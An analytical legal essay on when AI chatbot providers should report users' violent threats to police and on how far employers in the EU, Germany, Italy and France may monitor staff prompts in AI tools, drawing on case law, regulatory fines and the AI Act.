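Therapists have faced a version of this problem for decades. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at a University of California clinic that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

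In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the psychologist called the police, but his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. People often cite the case as an argument for calling the police, but the court required reasonable protection for the victim, and a police report is only one way to provide it.

In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court considered when confidentiality should give way, after a psychiatrist heard an accused man describe plans to kill. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. By imminence it meant a sense of urgency, even if the harm might happen some time in the future. On that reading, a detailed plan to attack a school next winter could qualify in June, so a company could keep the word "imminent" in its policy and still report a user months before a planned attack.

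The comparison with a therapist is flawed for three reasons. A therapist has met the patient, usually knows who they are, and can ask what they meant, while a provider's reviewer may have only a false name and a page of text that could be fiction. The therapist can also arrange another appointment, change the treatment or seek a hospital admission, but the provider can mostly just show the user a message, ban them or report them to the police. Finally, a provider that adopted the same duty would have to search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who never entered treatment, whereas a therapist hears only what a few dozen patients choose to say.

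Patients also normally learn the limits of confidentiality at the start. The woman in Florida apparently didn't know that anyone at Anthropic could read her chats.

However, a provider may have more responsibility than a therapist in one respect, because its own product takes part in the conversation and can make things worse. A company whose chatbot has encouraged a user's violent ideas can't reasonably call itself a bystander.

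### Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require social media and chatbot companies above a certain size to publish digital safety plans. Under section 58, chatbot companies would disclose their criteria for escalating cases. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's bulletin published on 12 June, the bill had passed only its first reading, with two more to come in the House of Commons and three in the Senate.

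Most of the chatbot rules concern what the system does. Companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot incites violence, encourages suicide or poses as a doctor, and would need emergency measures for crises. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including how many users a company must have before the law applies to it. Fines could reach 5% of global annual revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

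A duty to disclose criteria is useful, but it doesn't set a threshold for reporting. OpenAI had already published a summary in August 2025 that mentioned human review and imminent threats. If a paragraph like that satisfied section 58, users and legislators would learn very little, so the section's value depends on how much detail the new commission can demand.

British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). If a company can be prosecuted for missing an attacker but faces no penalty for mistaken reports, it may report far more users than it should.

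### What a published threshold should contain

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, named after the US numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services, proposes a middle course. Providers would have to maintain, disclose and follow an escalation policy, but would have no general duty to monitor. After human review, they would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. They would have discretion over material that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and could direct some people in crisis to 988. The duty to follow the policy matters most, because a regulator can check whether a provider has complied.

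Requiring a threat to be specific is more doubtful. OpenAI stopped relying on a stated target, method and time because some dangerous users never mention them. A published policy should instead explain what can make up for a missing detail, such as evidence that the user has obtained a weapon, keeps returning to the same plan, or was previously banned for violence. It should also define "imminent" in terms of time or urgency, and say how the company treats fiction, jokes and talk of suicide. Suicidal thinking is common among mass shooters, so a company that reviews self-harm and violence to others in separate queues may miss people who talk about both.

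The policy should name the role that makes the final decision and require written reasons when someone overrules the reviewers. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, observe that accountability at AI companies is spread among executives and system designers. Lehane's role is in dispute partly because outsiders have no record to consult.

Users also need to know what the company would send. A first report could contain the threatening passages and enough context to understand them. The police could then seek a warrant for the rest of the account. A trained threat assessment team, where one exists, is often a better recipient than a patrol officer. The company should tell the user about the report afterwards, unless this would create a danger or harm an investigation, and correct its own records if the report proves mistaken.

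Company accounts need a separate rule. One specialist told *Mother Jones* about half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of which involved a risk of workplace violence. Yet an AI industry source called business accounts a "total blind spot", because providers sell them with a promise that they will rarely look inside. If flags go to the customer, the first person to read an employee's violent fantasy may be the employer, who can fire the employee without telling anyone who could help. The contract should specify who assesses such flags and bar sharing them with the employee's line manager unless the manager is in danger.

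Publishing the criteria for reporting users will help some attackers avoid meeting them. But the company can keep its classifier settings secret, and many people who describe their plans to a chatbot are not very careful. Publishing annual figures on disclosures to the police, as Geist proposes, carries even less risk. The figures would be more useful if they also showed how many cases people had reviewed, how many reports led the police to find a real danger, and how many proved mistaken. A company could then adjust its reporting threshold using evidence from more than one terrible case.

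## What may an employer monitor under data protection law?

An employer in the European Union may monitor some of what its staff type into AI tools, but owning the account and the laptop doesn't entitle it to read everything. It needs a legal ground under the GDPR and a specific aim, and the monitoring must be proportionate to that aim. Member states can add stricter rules for workplaces.

Most of the cases that set these limits concern emails, web browsing, keystrokes or cameras, so applying them to prompts takes some judgement. The summary of Ius Laboris' *Workplace Data Privacy Update No. 7, June 2026* (2026), a survey by an alliance of employment law firms, mentions tracking chips in work clothes in Slovenia and Turkish guidelines on generative AI at work, but no decision about an employer reading prompts.

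### Consent and the other legal grounds

Employees are rarely free to refuse consent, because the employer asking for it also sets their pay and can dismiss them. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB therefore advises employers not to rely on consent for most processing of staff data.

Under a law of the German state of Hesse, quoted in the CJEU's *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023), an employee's consent may still be free if it brings them a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee want the same thing. For example, an employee who has lost a document might freely let the IT department open one chat to recover it. Consent is much less likely to be free if employees must accept a scan of every prompt to use the chatbot.

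The employer usually has to find another ground. An employment contract justifies only the processing it requires, such as paying wages, and a company can employ someone without reading their prompts. A legal obligation may justify keeping certain records, such as client communications that a financial firm has to archive. For other monitoring, most private employers will rely on legitimate interests, with the same three tests that apply to AI providers. Public authorities can't use that ground when they perform their tasks, so a ministry would have to base its monitoring on a public task laid down in law.

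The balance of interests also differs between an employer and a provider. An employer searches the logs of far fewer people, but it knows each of them by name and can discipline or dismiss them over what it finds.

A GDPR exception lets an employer process health data when it needs to do so to meet its duties or exercise its rights under employment law. The exception covers a sick note that an employee hands in, but it hardly covers an email about a diagnosis that the employer comes across while looking for leaked customer lists.

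### Article 88 and the German rules

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, by statute or collective agreement. These rules must include suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, legitimate interests and fundamental rights, particularly with regard to transparency, transfers of data within a corporate group, and monitoring systems at work.

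States can add their own protections, as Slovakia does in its Labour Code. According to ULC Legal, an employer there may not monitor staff or check their work email without serious reasons connected with the particular nature of its business. It must also discuss the scope, method and duration of the monitoring with employee representatives. ULC Legal concludes that even a legitimate wish to prevent data leaks doesn't automatically allow an employer to read all prompts and conversations.

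In March 2023 the CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, ruled in case C-34/21 that a national rule on employee data can't merely repeat the GDPR's general conditions. It must have content specific to employment and include the safeguards that Article 88 requires. The case arose in Hesse, where a teachers' staff committee went to court because schools had streamed lessons during the pandemic without the teachers' consent. A Hesse provision allowed employers to process staff data where this was necessary for the employment relationship. The provision appeared to add nothing to the GDPR's existing ground for processing needed for a contract, but the Court left the final decision to the German judges. National courts must disregard a provision that doesn't meet the requirements, unless it can serve as the legal basis for a legal obligation or a public task.

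The ruling directly affected section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, whose first sentence closely resembles the Hesse provision. Schmidt (2026), in *Datenschutz und Betriebsverfassung*, reports that the Federal Labour Court held in May 2023 that this sentence is not a valid "more specific rule" because it lacks the required safeguards. The sentence can still be used for data that works councils need for their own duties. Private employers can still rely on the GDPR's grounds of contract and legitimate interests, under which the processing must also be necessary. They can also negotiate a works agreement, which must also meet the GDPR's standards.

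Germany still has no statute that lets employers and staff know in advance which kinds of monitoring are acceptable. Within days of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner called for a federal law on employee data, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. In March 2026, Schmidt was still citing a ministry draft.

Section 26 has a separate rule for investigating suspected crimes. The employer must have documented facts suggesting that the employee committed a crime in the course of employment. The processing must be necessary to uncover the crime, and its nature and extent must not be disproportionate to the suspicion. The Court of Justice did not examine this rule, but the rule has a better chance of meeting the requirements of Article 88 than the section's first sentence, because it addresses a situation specific to work and contains real protections.

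Under this rule, an employer with evidence that a salesperson had used a chatbot to copy a customer list for a competitor could examine that person's chats from the relevant days. It could not search everyone's chats to find out whether anyone had done this. A classifier alert would often be too weak to count as such evidence, especially for rare kinds of misuse, where most alerts are wrong. A cautious employer would first read only the flagged passage, record why it was suspicious, and look further only if it still seemed suspicious.

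### *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

The leading European judgment on reading employees' messages concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest. Suciu (2017) comments on the case in *ECtHR 5 September 2017 (Barbulescu), Application no. 61496/08, Privacy*. Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment, and he had signed the rules. In July 2007 he told the company that he used the account only for work. The company then produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and fiancée, some intimate, and dismissed him two weeks later.

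The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2016 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed with them by six votes to one, but the Court's Grand Chamber reversed that decision in September 2017. It held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. It found that Romania had violated Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence because its courts had failed to strike a fair balance between his interests and the company's.

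In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights set out six factors for national courts to consider: advance notice, the extent of the intrusion, the employer's reasons, less intrusive alternatives, the consequences for the employee, and safeguards. The factors are addressed to courts and other authorities because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not companies. Those courts would hear a challenge to a dismissal based on an employee's AI prompts. Data protection authorities apply the GDPR instead, but they have looked at much the same facts when fining employers.

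### Notice before anyone reads

Bărbulescu knew that the company had banned private use and had dismissed a colleague for it, but not that it might read what he wrote. The Court held that employers should normally tell employees the nature of any monitoring before it starts, particularly if it will give the employer access to content.

An AI policy that says "no private use" would therefore not be enough. Staff need to know whether the employer can read their prompts, the model's replies and uploaded files, and who might read them. A notice can hardly cover the older chats that some monitoring products load when installed, because staff had no reason to expect anyone to read those chats when they wrote them.

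Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation where a supermarket that suspected theft had hidden cameras at its tills for ten days. The Court's *Guide on case-law of the Convention* explains that if an employer fails on one factor, such as notice, the other safeguards become more important and may make up for it. Relying on this exception is a considerable risk, however. In 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a company €100,000 for using hidden cameras to catch thieves. According to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025), the company couldn't show that the system was temporary and proportionate. A permanent secret search of everyone's chats would fail this test, though secretly reading one suspect's chats for a week might pass it.

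Giving employees notice protects an employer much more in the United States than in Europe. Federal law generally lets an employer monitor what staff do on its own computers, including their personal activity, and a written policy further strengthens the employer's legal position, according to the textbook publisher OpenStax. *Managing workplace monitoring surveillance*, a guide from SHRM, an association of personnel managers, advises employers to disclose surveillance because disclosure removes the expectation of privacy on which employees often base their lawsuits. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but federal law has no general requirement. Employees' own phones and laptops usually have more protection, unless the employee has consented to monitoring. A clear notice could therefore end many American disputes over monitoring prompts,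 but a European employer that gave the same notice would still have to justify the monitoring itself.

### How much the employer records, and for how long

The second factor in *Bărbulescu* is the extent of the monitoring. The Court distinguishes between monitoring the flow of messages and monitoring their content. It also asks whether the employer monitored all communications or only some, for how long, and how many people had access to the results. Bărbulescu's employer appears to have recorded all his messages in real time throughout the monitoring period and printed them out.

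A log of who used a chatbot and when is thus easier to justify than the text of the chats, but employers can break the law with metadata alone. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000 for how long it kept its logs. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), the region kept email metadata, including subject lines, for 90 days and logs of staff web browsing, including failed attempts to reach blocked sites, for 12 months. It also planned to keep requests to its new IT helpdesk for 78 months, though DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) gives the period as nearly ten years. The fine comprised €25,000 for the browsing logs, €20,000 for the email metadata and €5,000 for the helpdesk data.

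Under Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, an employer needs a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate before it uses equipment that could monitor staff remotely. Guidelines issued in 2024 by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, allow employers to keep email metadata for up to 21 days without such an agreement or permission. Lombardy's regional government signed a union agreement only after an inspection had begun, and the Garante held that the agreement could not justify data storage from before it was signed.

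In its defence, the region said it had never used the logs to check an employee's behaviour. It had also divided the browsing data among three contractors. One held the browsing logs with the computers' internet addresses, another could match an address to a machine, and the third knew who used the machine. The region said it joined the three records only after a serious security alarm or a justified request from a court, and that no alarm had required this in the previous 12 months. However, DLA Piper reports that the Garante held that the Workers' Statute applies as soon as an employer could use metadata to monitor staff, even if it does not do so routinely.

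A proposed change to the GDPR would probably not have helped the region. According to Ius Laboris' *Workplace Data Privacy Update* (2026), the European Commission wants information to count as personal data only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. The GDPR might then not have applied to each contractor's handling of its own share of the records, but the region could still have had the shares recombined.

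Lombardy also pointed out that Microsoft had fixed the retention period for email metadata at 90 days and did not let administrators shorten it. An employer using ChatGPT Enterprise faces a similar problem, because the minimum retention period for chats is 90 days. The Garante's 21-day limit applies to email metadata, and staff may want their old chats, so the authority might accept longer storage for chats. But an Italian employer would be unwise to assume so without an agreement with the unions, and would find it much harder to defend the six years for which Anthropic stores some agent transcripts by default.

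After the decision, the region had to cut how long it stored browsing logs to 90 days and anonymise them afterwards, encrypt email metadata, and limit access to authorised staff. It also had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to employees, which the GDPR requires before high-risk monitoring starts.

A union agreement does not make every kind of monitoring lawful. In another Italian case, an employee facing disciplinary proceedings discovered that constant monitoring had recorded visits to Facebook and YouTube. The Garante fined the employer €84,000. Global Referral Group's *privacy e lavoro necessaire informative complete* reports that the Garante considered indiscriminate checks on browsing unlawful even with a union agreement.

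The CNIL took a similar view of constant measurement when it fined a small estate agency €40,000 on 19 December 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025) reports that the company filmed its offices and break areas continuously, with sound, and installed software on the computers of staff working from home. The software recorded inactivity whenever someone did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time of between three and 15 minutes. It also took regular screenshots, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. According to Hogan Lovells, it measured the time people spent on websites the company had classed as productive.

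The company said it wanted the cameras to prevent damage to its property, but French courts consider constant filming of staff disproportionate for that purpose. The CNIL pointed out that the software was also a poor measure of work, because an employee who isn't typing may be in a meeting or on the telephone. HR Policy Global's *GDPR* records the company's defence that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that the CNIL found use of the software from September 2021 to October 2022. Neither defence succeeded, and the rules the company breached included the GDPR's requirements on informing people.

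Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's warehouses in France, received the largest of the French fines, €32 million, in December 2023. Workers there used handheld scanners that recorded their activity in great detail. HRreview's *Amazon fined millions for ‘excessive’ worker surveillance* explains that the CNIL objected to three automatic alerts. One went off when a worker scanned items too quickly, and the other two measured pauses. Workers might therefore have to justify every break. The CNIL also considered it excessive to keep all the data and the resulting statistics on every worker for 31 days.

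The CNIL did not dispute that Amazon had a legitimate interest in monitoring its workers in detail and in real time, as Workplace Insight's *Hefty fine for Amazon has implications for employee surveillance policy* notes. It objected to how precisely the system measured people and how long Amazon kept the results. The fine was about 3% of the subsidiary's annual turnover. Amazon rejected the findings as factually wrong and reserved the right to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

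An employer could easily repeat these mistakes with AI usage logs, which record the time of every prompt. A manager could rank staff by prompts per hour or treat a long gap between prompts as idleness. But someone who rarely uses the chatbot may be good at their job, and someone who sends fifty prompts may be struggling with a bad answer. Such monitoring would intrude on everyone and reveal little about their work, so it would be very hard to defend as necessary.

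### A reason to look at one person

The third factor is the employer's reasons for monitoring. One of the Romanian courts had cited the risks of damage to IT systems, liability for illegal activity online, and the loss of trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed these as theoretical because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them.

Many employers would give the same reasons for reading prompts. These reasons justify training, a policy, or software that warns an employee who is about to paste in a customer's card number, but they are too general to justify reading a particular person's conversations.

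Germany's Federal Labour Court applied similar reasoning to a keylogger in July 2017. The employer had told its staff that it would log all internet traffic and use of its systems, and had asked anyone who disagreed to say so. It then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots on a web developer's computer. The developer admitted doing some private programming and some work for a family business, and the employer dismissed him. The court held that his failure to object was not consent. The employer had no suspicion, based on facts, of a crime or other serious breach of duty when it installed the software, so the court refused to let it use the recordings and held the dismissal invalid.

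Under the court's ruling, an employer may still make milder checks without suspecting anyone in particular, as long as the checks are open, follow neutral criteria and don't put staff under constant pressure. An announced check of a few randomly chosen company chats each month would be close to this. A manager continuously reviewing every employee's complete prompts would be much more like the keylogger case. The comparison isn't exact, since a prompt log contains what the employee chose to send, while a keylogger also captures passwords and deleted sentences. But people tend to explain more to a chatbot than they would type into a search engine.

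Denmark's data protection authority took a similar approach to a dental practice that had secretly recorded several conversations with an employee. The practice thought it might need the recordings in court. According to Ius Laboris's January survey, the authority accepted that protecting oneself against a legal claim can be a legitimate interest, but it found no concrete sign at the time that the employee meant to bring one. The employee took legal action more than three years after the first recording. The authority also said the practice should have announced the recordings in advance, because nobody expects them. It issued "serious criticism" of the dental practice.

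An employer that breaks a data protection rule may still be able to use the resulting evidence in court. Schmidt describes a 2023 Federal Labour Court decision that judges can usually consider footage of deliberate misconduct from an openly visible camera, since the employee knew about the camera and acted anyway. A regional labour court in Düsseldorf has asked the Court of Justice about the use of unlawfully processed data as evidence, and the advocate general advised that national law should decide. German employers may therefore win some dismissal cases with evidence from logs they kept for too long, even if the data protection authority can still fine them. Employees would then have less protection in practice than the fines suggest.

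The fourth factor is whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading the full content, which is often possible with AI tools. ULC Legal suggests blocking unapproved services, warning users before they enter sensitive data, detecting categories of data without reading the whole text, and reviewing anonymised logs. If software can stop a customer list from leaving the company, the employer has little reason to keep the surrounding conversation.

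An employer's reasons for monitoring are also stronger in some workplaces than in others. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has better grounds than an advertising agency to scan all prompts for signs of weapons work, because a single missed case could be disastrous. An automatic scan that looks only for such content, and shows a person only the flagged passages, could be proportionate there even if no individual is under suspicion. The laboratory could not use the same argument to justify searching for complaints about management or for private chats during working hours.

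### Who reads the results, and what happens next

The fifth and sixth factors in *Bărbulescu* concern what the employer does with the information and how it prevents abuse. The Romanian courts had not considered that Bărbulescu received the most severe penalty available. They had also failed to establish whether the company had read his messages before it first asked him to explain himself. The Court objected to letting employers open the content of messages at any stage of disciplinary proceedings.

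An employer that opens a worker's AI conversation after finding signs of a breach should be able to show when it did so, who opened it and why. It should also use the results only for the purpose it announced. If a company scanning chats for leaked passwords finds an invitation to a union meeting, it has no legitimate use for the invitation, which suggests the sender belongs to a union. The Garante charged Lombardy with, among other things, breaching the conditions for reusing metadata to manage staff and an Italian ban on collecting information unrelated to work.

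The number of people who could read staff records was central to the Hamburg data protection commissioner's fine of €35.3 million against the clothing company H&M in October 2020. Managers at its service centre in Nuremberg held "welcome back talks" with employees returning from holiday or sick leave, and recorded details of their holidays, symptoms and diagnoses. Some managers also recorded family problems and religious beliefs they had learned about in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, which the company combined with performance reviews to profile staff for employment decisions. The practice became known in October 2019, when a technical error made the files accessible to the whole company for several hours.

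H&M's managers wrote these notes themselves, but employees who use a chatbot may create a similar file unintentionally, by asking for help with a letter to a doctor or a difficult conversation with a spouse. An employer that lets every line manager search this material would come close to what H&M did. Limiting access to a small security team reduces the risk, particularly if that team passes on only what concerns the suspected breach.

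Bărbulescu lost his job for using company resources privately, not for poor work. Suciu also warns that an employer could adopt a strict ban on private use as a pretext for dismissing people it no longer wants. Almost everyone breaks such a rule occasionally, so a complete log of prompts would let the employer choose whom to punish.

The Court also said employees must be able to ask a judge to decide whether the monitoring was lawful. To do that, they need to know what the employer has collected. The GDPR gives them a right of access, but according to the June survey from Ius Laboris, a French court of appeal refused to let employees use it to obtain wholesale copies of their work emails. A request for the chats that a company used in a disciplinary case should be more likely to succeed than a request for several years of prompts.

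### When the monitoring software is itself high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act adds rules for some of the software that employers might use to examine prompts. The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because staff use it at work.

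Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends more on its intended purpose than on the data it uses. A filter that blocks card numbers is probably not high-risk, because it assesses the text rather than the employee, but software that gives each person a risk score based on their prompts probably is. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people. An employer who uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank staff by their prompts could take on the heavier duties of a provider, because this gives the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose.

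Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. Employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. All organisations that use these systems must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

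That last duty covers records of how the monitoring system operated, so that someone can later check whether it worked properly. It does not require the employer to keep six months of employees' chats. The record of an alert could include its time, category and the decision that followed, without a copy of the conversation.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, voice and the way a person types. Software that detected stress from an employee's typing rhythm would therefore be illegal, but software that estimated stress only from the wording of prompts would probably fall outside the ban, even though the employee might find it just as intrusive. Software of the second kind could still be high-risk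 under the Act if it evaluated workers' behaviour, and a score that suggested depression would be health data under the GDPR.

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since 2 February 2025. Employers' duties under Article 26 for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted this year, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as ULC Legal explains. The GDPR already requires employers to tell staff about the monitoring and to justify it. Once the Article 26 duties apply, employers will have to inform workers' representatives about a high-risk system, but any right to refuse it has to come from national labour law or a collective agreement.

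## When must workers' representatives agree to the monitoring?

In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing an AI tool whose logs it could use to check on staff, even if it does not plan to look at them. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled that this agreement was not needed for private ChatGPT accounts, because the employer had no access to them. Austria and the Netherlands also require the works council's consent for many kinds of monitoring. Italian employers need either an agreement with union representatives or official permission, while French employers only have to ask workers' representatives for their opinion first.

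### "Intended to monitor"

In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices "intended to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair has the deciding vote. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The employer pays the board's costs.

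Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, treats a device as intended for monitoring if it is objectively able to collect and record information about an employee's behaviour or performance, whatever the employer wants it for. This is much broader than a literal reading of the rule, which would cover a camera pointed at a till but not a chatbot that happens to keep logs.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016) applies this test broadly. A group of blood donation services with about 1,300 employees had opened a Facebook page where visitors could post. One visitor complained about how a member of staff had inserted a needle, and another accused a doctor of skipping an examination. The employer said it hadn't asked for these comments and didn't analyse them. The court held this irrelevant because collecting such information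 is already monitoring. Employees had to expect a post about their work at any time, and colleagues could often work out whom it described.

The works council wanted the whole page deleted, but the court only ordered the employer to switch off visitor posts until the council agreed or the conciliation board overruled it. Facebook's statistics didn't identify individual employees. The ten or so people who ran the page shared one login, so the times of their own posts didn't show who had written them, and the lower court had found that the employer couldn't identify the authors by other means.

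An employer might try to avoid co-determination by giving a whole department one chatbot login, so that the logs don't identify individuals. This is unlikely to work for long, because people mention their own projects, managers and illnesses in prompts, and the company's network may record which laptop sent each prompt.

In 2022 the court considered software much closer to a company chatbot. A retailer wanted to run Microsoft Office 365 as a single, centrally administered system for all its sites. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), a central administrator could see when each user was or had been online and could open all the user data from the desktop applications. Nobody could technically limit these powers to particular employees. Both sides accepted that the employer could use the data to monitor staff, so the court repeated its test without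 having to settle a dispute on that point.

The dispute was over which works council had to agree. The council at a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees wanted to negotiate for its own site, although the general works council, which represents the whole company, had approved the software in April 2019. The court sided with the general works council because central monitoring required a single set of rules. It also refused to let the local council negotiate separately over individual programs such as Teams. For a company-wide chatbot with one administrator, the general works council would probably also be the one that had to agree, so staff at a site with special concerns, such as a laboratory or a clinic, would have to rely on it to raise them.

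A works council may have a right of co-determination even if the employer stores no data. In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that the council had this right over headsets that let supervisors listen to conversations among staff, even though the system neither recorded nor stored the conversations. By the same logic, an employer that lets managers watch prompts live would need the works council's agreement even if it deleted every prompt a second later.

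### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

The employer in the Hamburg case was a global manufacturer of medical technology that wanted its staff to try generative AI. It published guidelines on its intranet and let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools for work. They had to open private accounts, pay any costs themselves and use the tools through a web browser. The company installed nothing on their computers. It didn't know who had opened an account, when they used it or what they typed (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

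On 18 December 2023 the works council emailed the company, asking it to take down the guidelines and to block the tools until the two sides had reached an agreement on AI. The company refused, and the council applied for an interim injunction, relying on three parts of section 87(1). The labour court rejected the application on 16 January 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24).

Under no. 1, a works council has a say over order and conduct in the workplace. German courts distinguish such conduct from the way people do their work, which the employer can direct alone. For example, the council has a say over a smoking ban but not over an instruction to use a certain drill. The Hamburg court regarded ChatGPT as a new work tool and the guidelines as instructions for using it.

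This part of the decision is not very safe to rely on. AI guidelines often cover private use or the reporting of colleagues who break the rules, and these provisions look more like rules of conduct. In July 2026 the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) still advised employers to agree clear rules on AI use with the works council under no. 1, and rated the legal risk of not doing so as high.

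Under no. 6, the monitoring rule, the court accepted that ChatGPT might record what employees did. But it found that any resulting pressure on them came from the provider, not from the employer, which couldn't see the data. Rödl's *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024) explains that the recording was irrelevant without such pressure from the employer. The guidelines also required employees to disclose AI-assisted work, but this didn't change the result because the employer would learn of the use from the employee, not from a technical device, as Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* points out.

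The browser was a harder question because its history could show the employer that someone had visited ChatGPT. Schulke and Papke report in *Germany* that the court thought these records might count as a monitoring device. The employer won partly because it already had an agreement on browsers with the group works council, so a company without such an agreement can't safely copy its approach.

Finally, the council invoked health protection under no. 7 because it feared that AI would put employees under mental stress. The court required a specific danger, which the council hadn't described. A better-prepared council might succeed, for instance with a risk assessment showing that staff feel under constant observation.

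The court added that section 90 of the Act requires an employer to inform and consult the works council about planned AI systems. The council can insist on being informed and consulted, but it can't use section 90 to force an agreement or stop the project.

The decision comes from a court of first instance in interim proceedings, so other courts needn't follow it. Its treatment of no. 6 is still persuasive on its facts, because the Hamburg employer could read nothing, whereas the employer in the Facebook case could read visitors' posts. It probably also matters that the scheme was voluntary. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court gave a works council a say where an employer had ordered its staff to use a customer's fingerprint scanner. An employer that ordered everyone to open a private ChatGPT account could face a similar argument about the provider's monitoring.

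This result lets an employer avoid negotiating over no. 6 by sending staff to private accounts. The employer then loses control of its own data, because it has no contract with the provider to protect the customer list or the hospital letter that staff upload. The works council gets no say over who reads the prompts at OpenAI or Anthropic. If staff open the accounts with company email addresses and the employer later takes them over, the reasoning of the Hamburg decision no longer applies.

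### Company accounts and security software

Almost none of the facts that helped the Hamburg employer apply to company accounts. Each employee has a personal login, the system records the time and text of each prompt, and an administrator may be able to export both. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) concludes that information about who used an AI tool, when and how often is enough to trigger co-determination. Fingerle and Schubert likewise expect courts to treat company AI accounts much like Office 365.

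An employer can't avoid needing the representatives' agreement by promising not to open the logs, because even a sincere promise may not bind the next head of security. Leaving an export function switched off doesn't help much either if an administrator can quickly switch it on. The employer would have a better argument if the contract and the technology prevented it from seeing any individual's use, but it would then lose most of the tools it wants for investigating leaks.

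Even after the works council has approved the chatbot, the employer would probably need a new agreement to connect software that searches old chats and scores employees for risk, because this adds a new way of monitoring them. According to Covington, a works council elected after an AI system has gone live can still claim its rights over that system. In a workplace that has never elected a council, nobody can use section 87, and employees have to rely on data protection law.

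Data-loss prevention software, which looks for card numbers, passwords or source code in what staff type, fits the test well. An alert that a named employee tried to paste a customer list into a chatbot is information about that employee's behaviour, whether or not the aim is to protect the company. A simpler filter that blocks the text, warns only the person typing and keeps no record is harder to classify, because the employer learns nothing about anyone.

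Employers sometimes cite the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017), which held that a works council had no say under no. 6 when a company automatically compared its employees' names with the EU's lists of terrorism suspects. Such a comparison shows whether a name is on a list and reveals nothing about how the person behaves at work. A classifier that searches prompts for weapons research does reveal something about behaviour, so the exception is unlikely to cover it, however serious the danger. The exception is also unlikely to cover Anthropic's planned system for sending flags to the customer, since the employer would receive reports about its own staff.

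If an employer goes ahead with monitoring without agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it, without having to show that the violation was especially serious. Covington warns that a court may suspend a system already in use, and may find that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on it. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), the council can have the unlawful situation ended but can't have its consequences undone. The better view is that keeping chats already exported continues the violation, but an employer might argue that they are only a consequence of it. A council that acts before the first export avoids this dispute.

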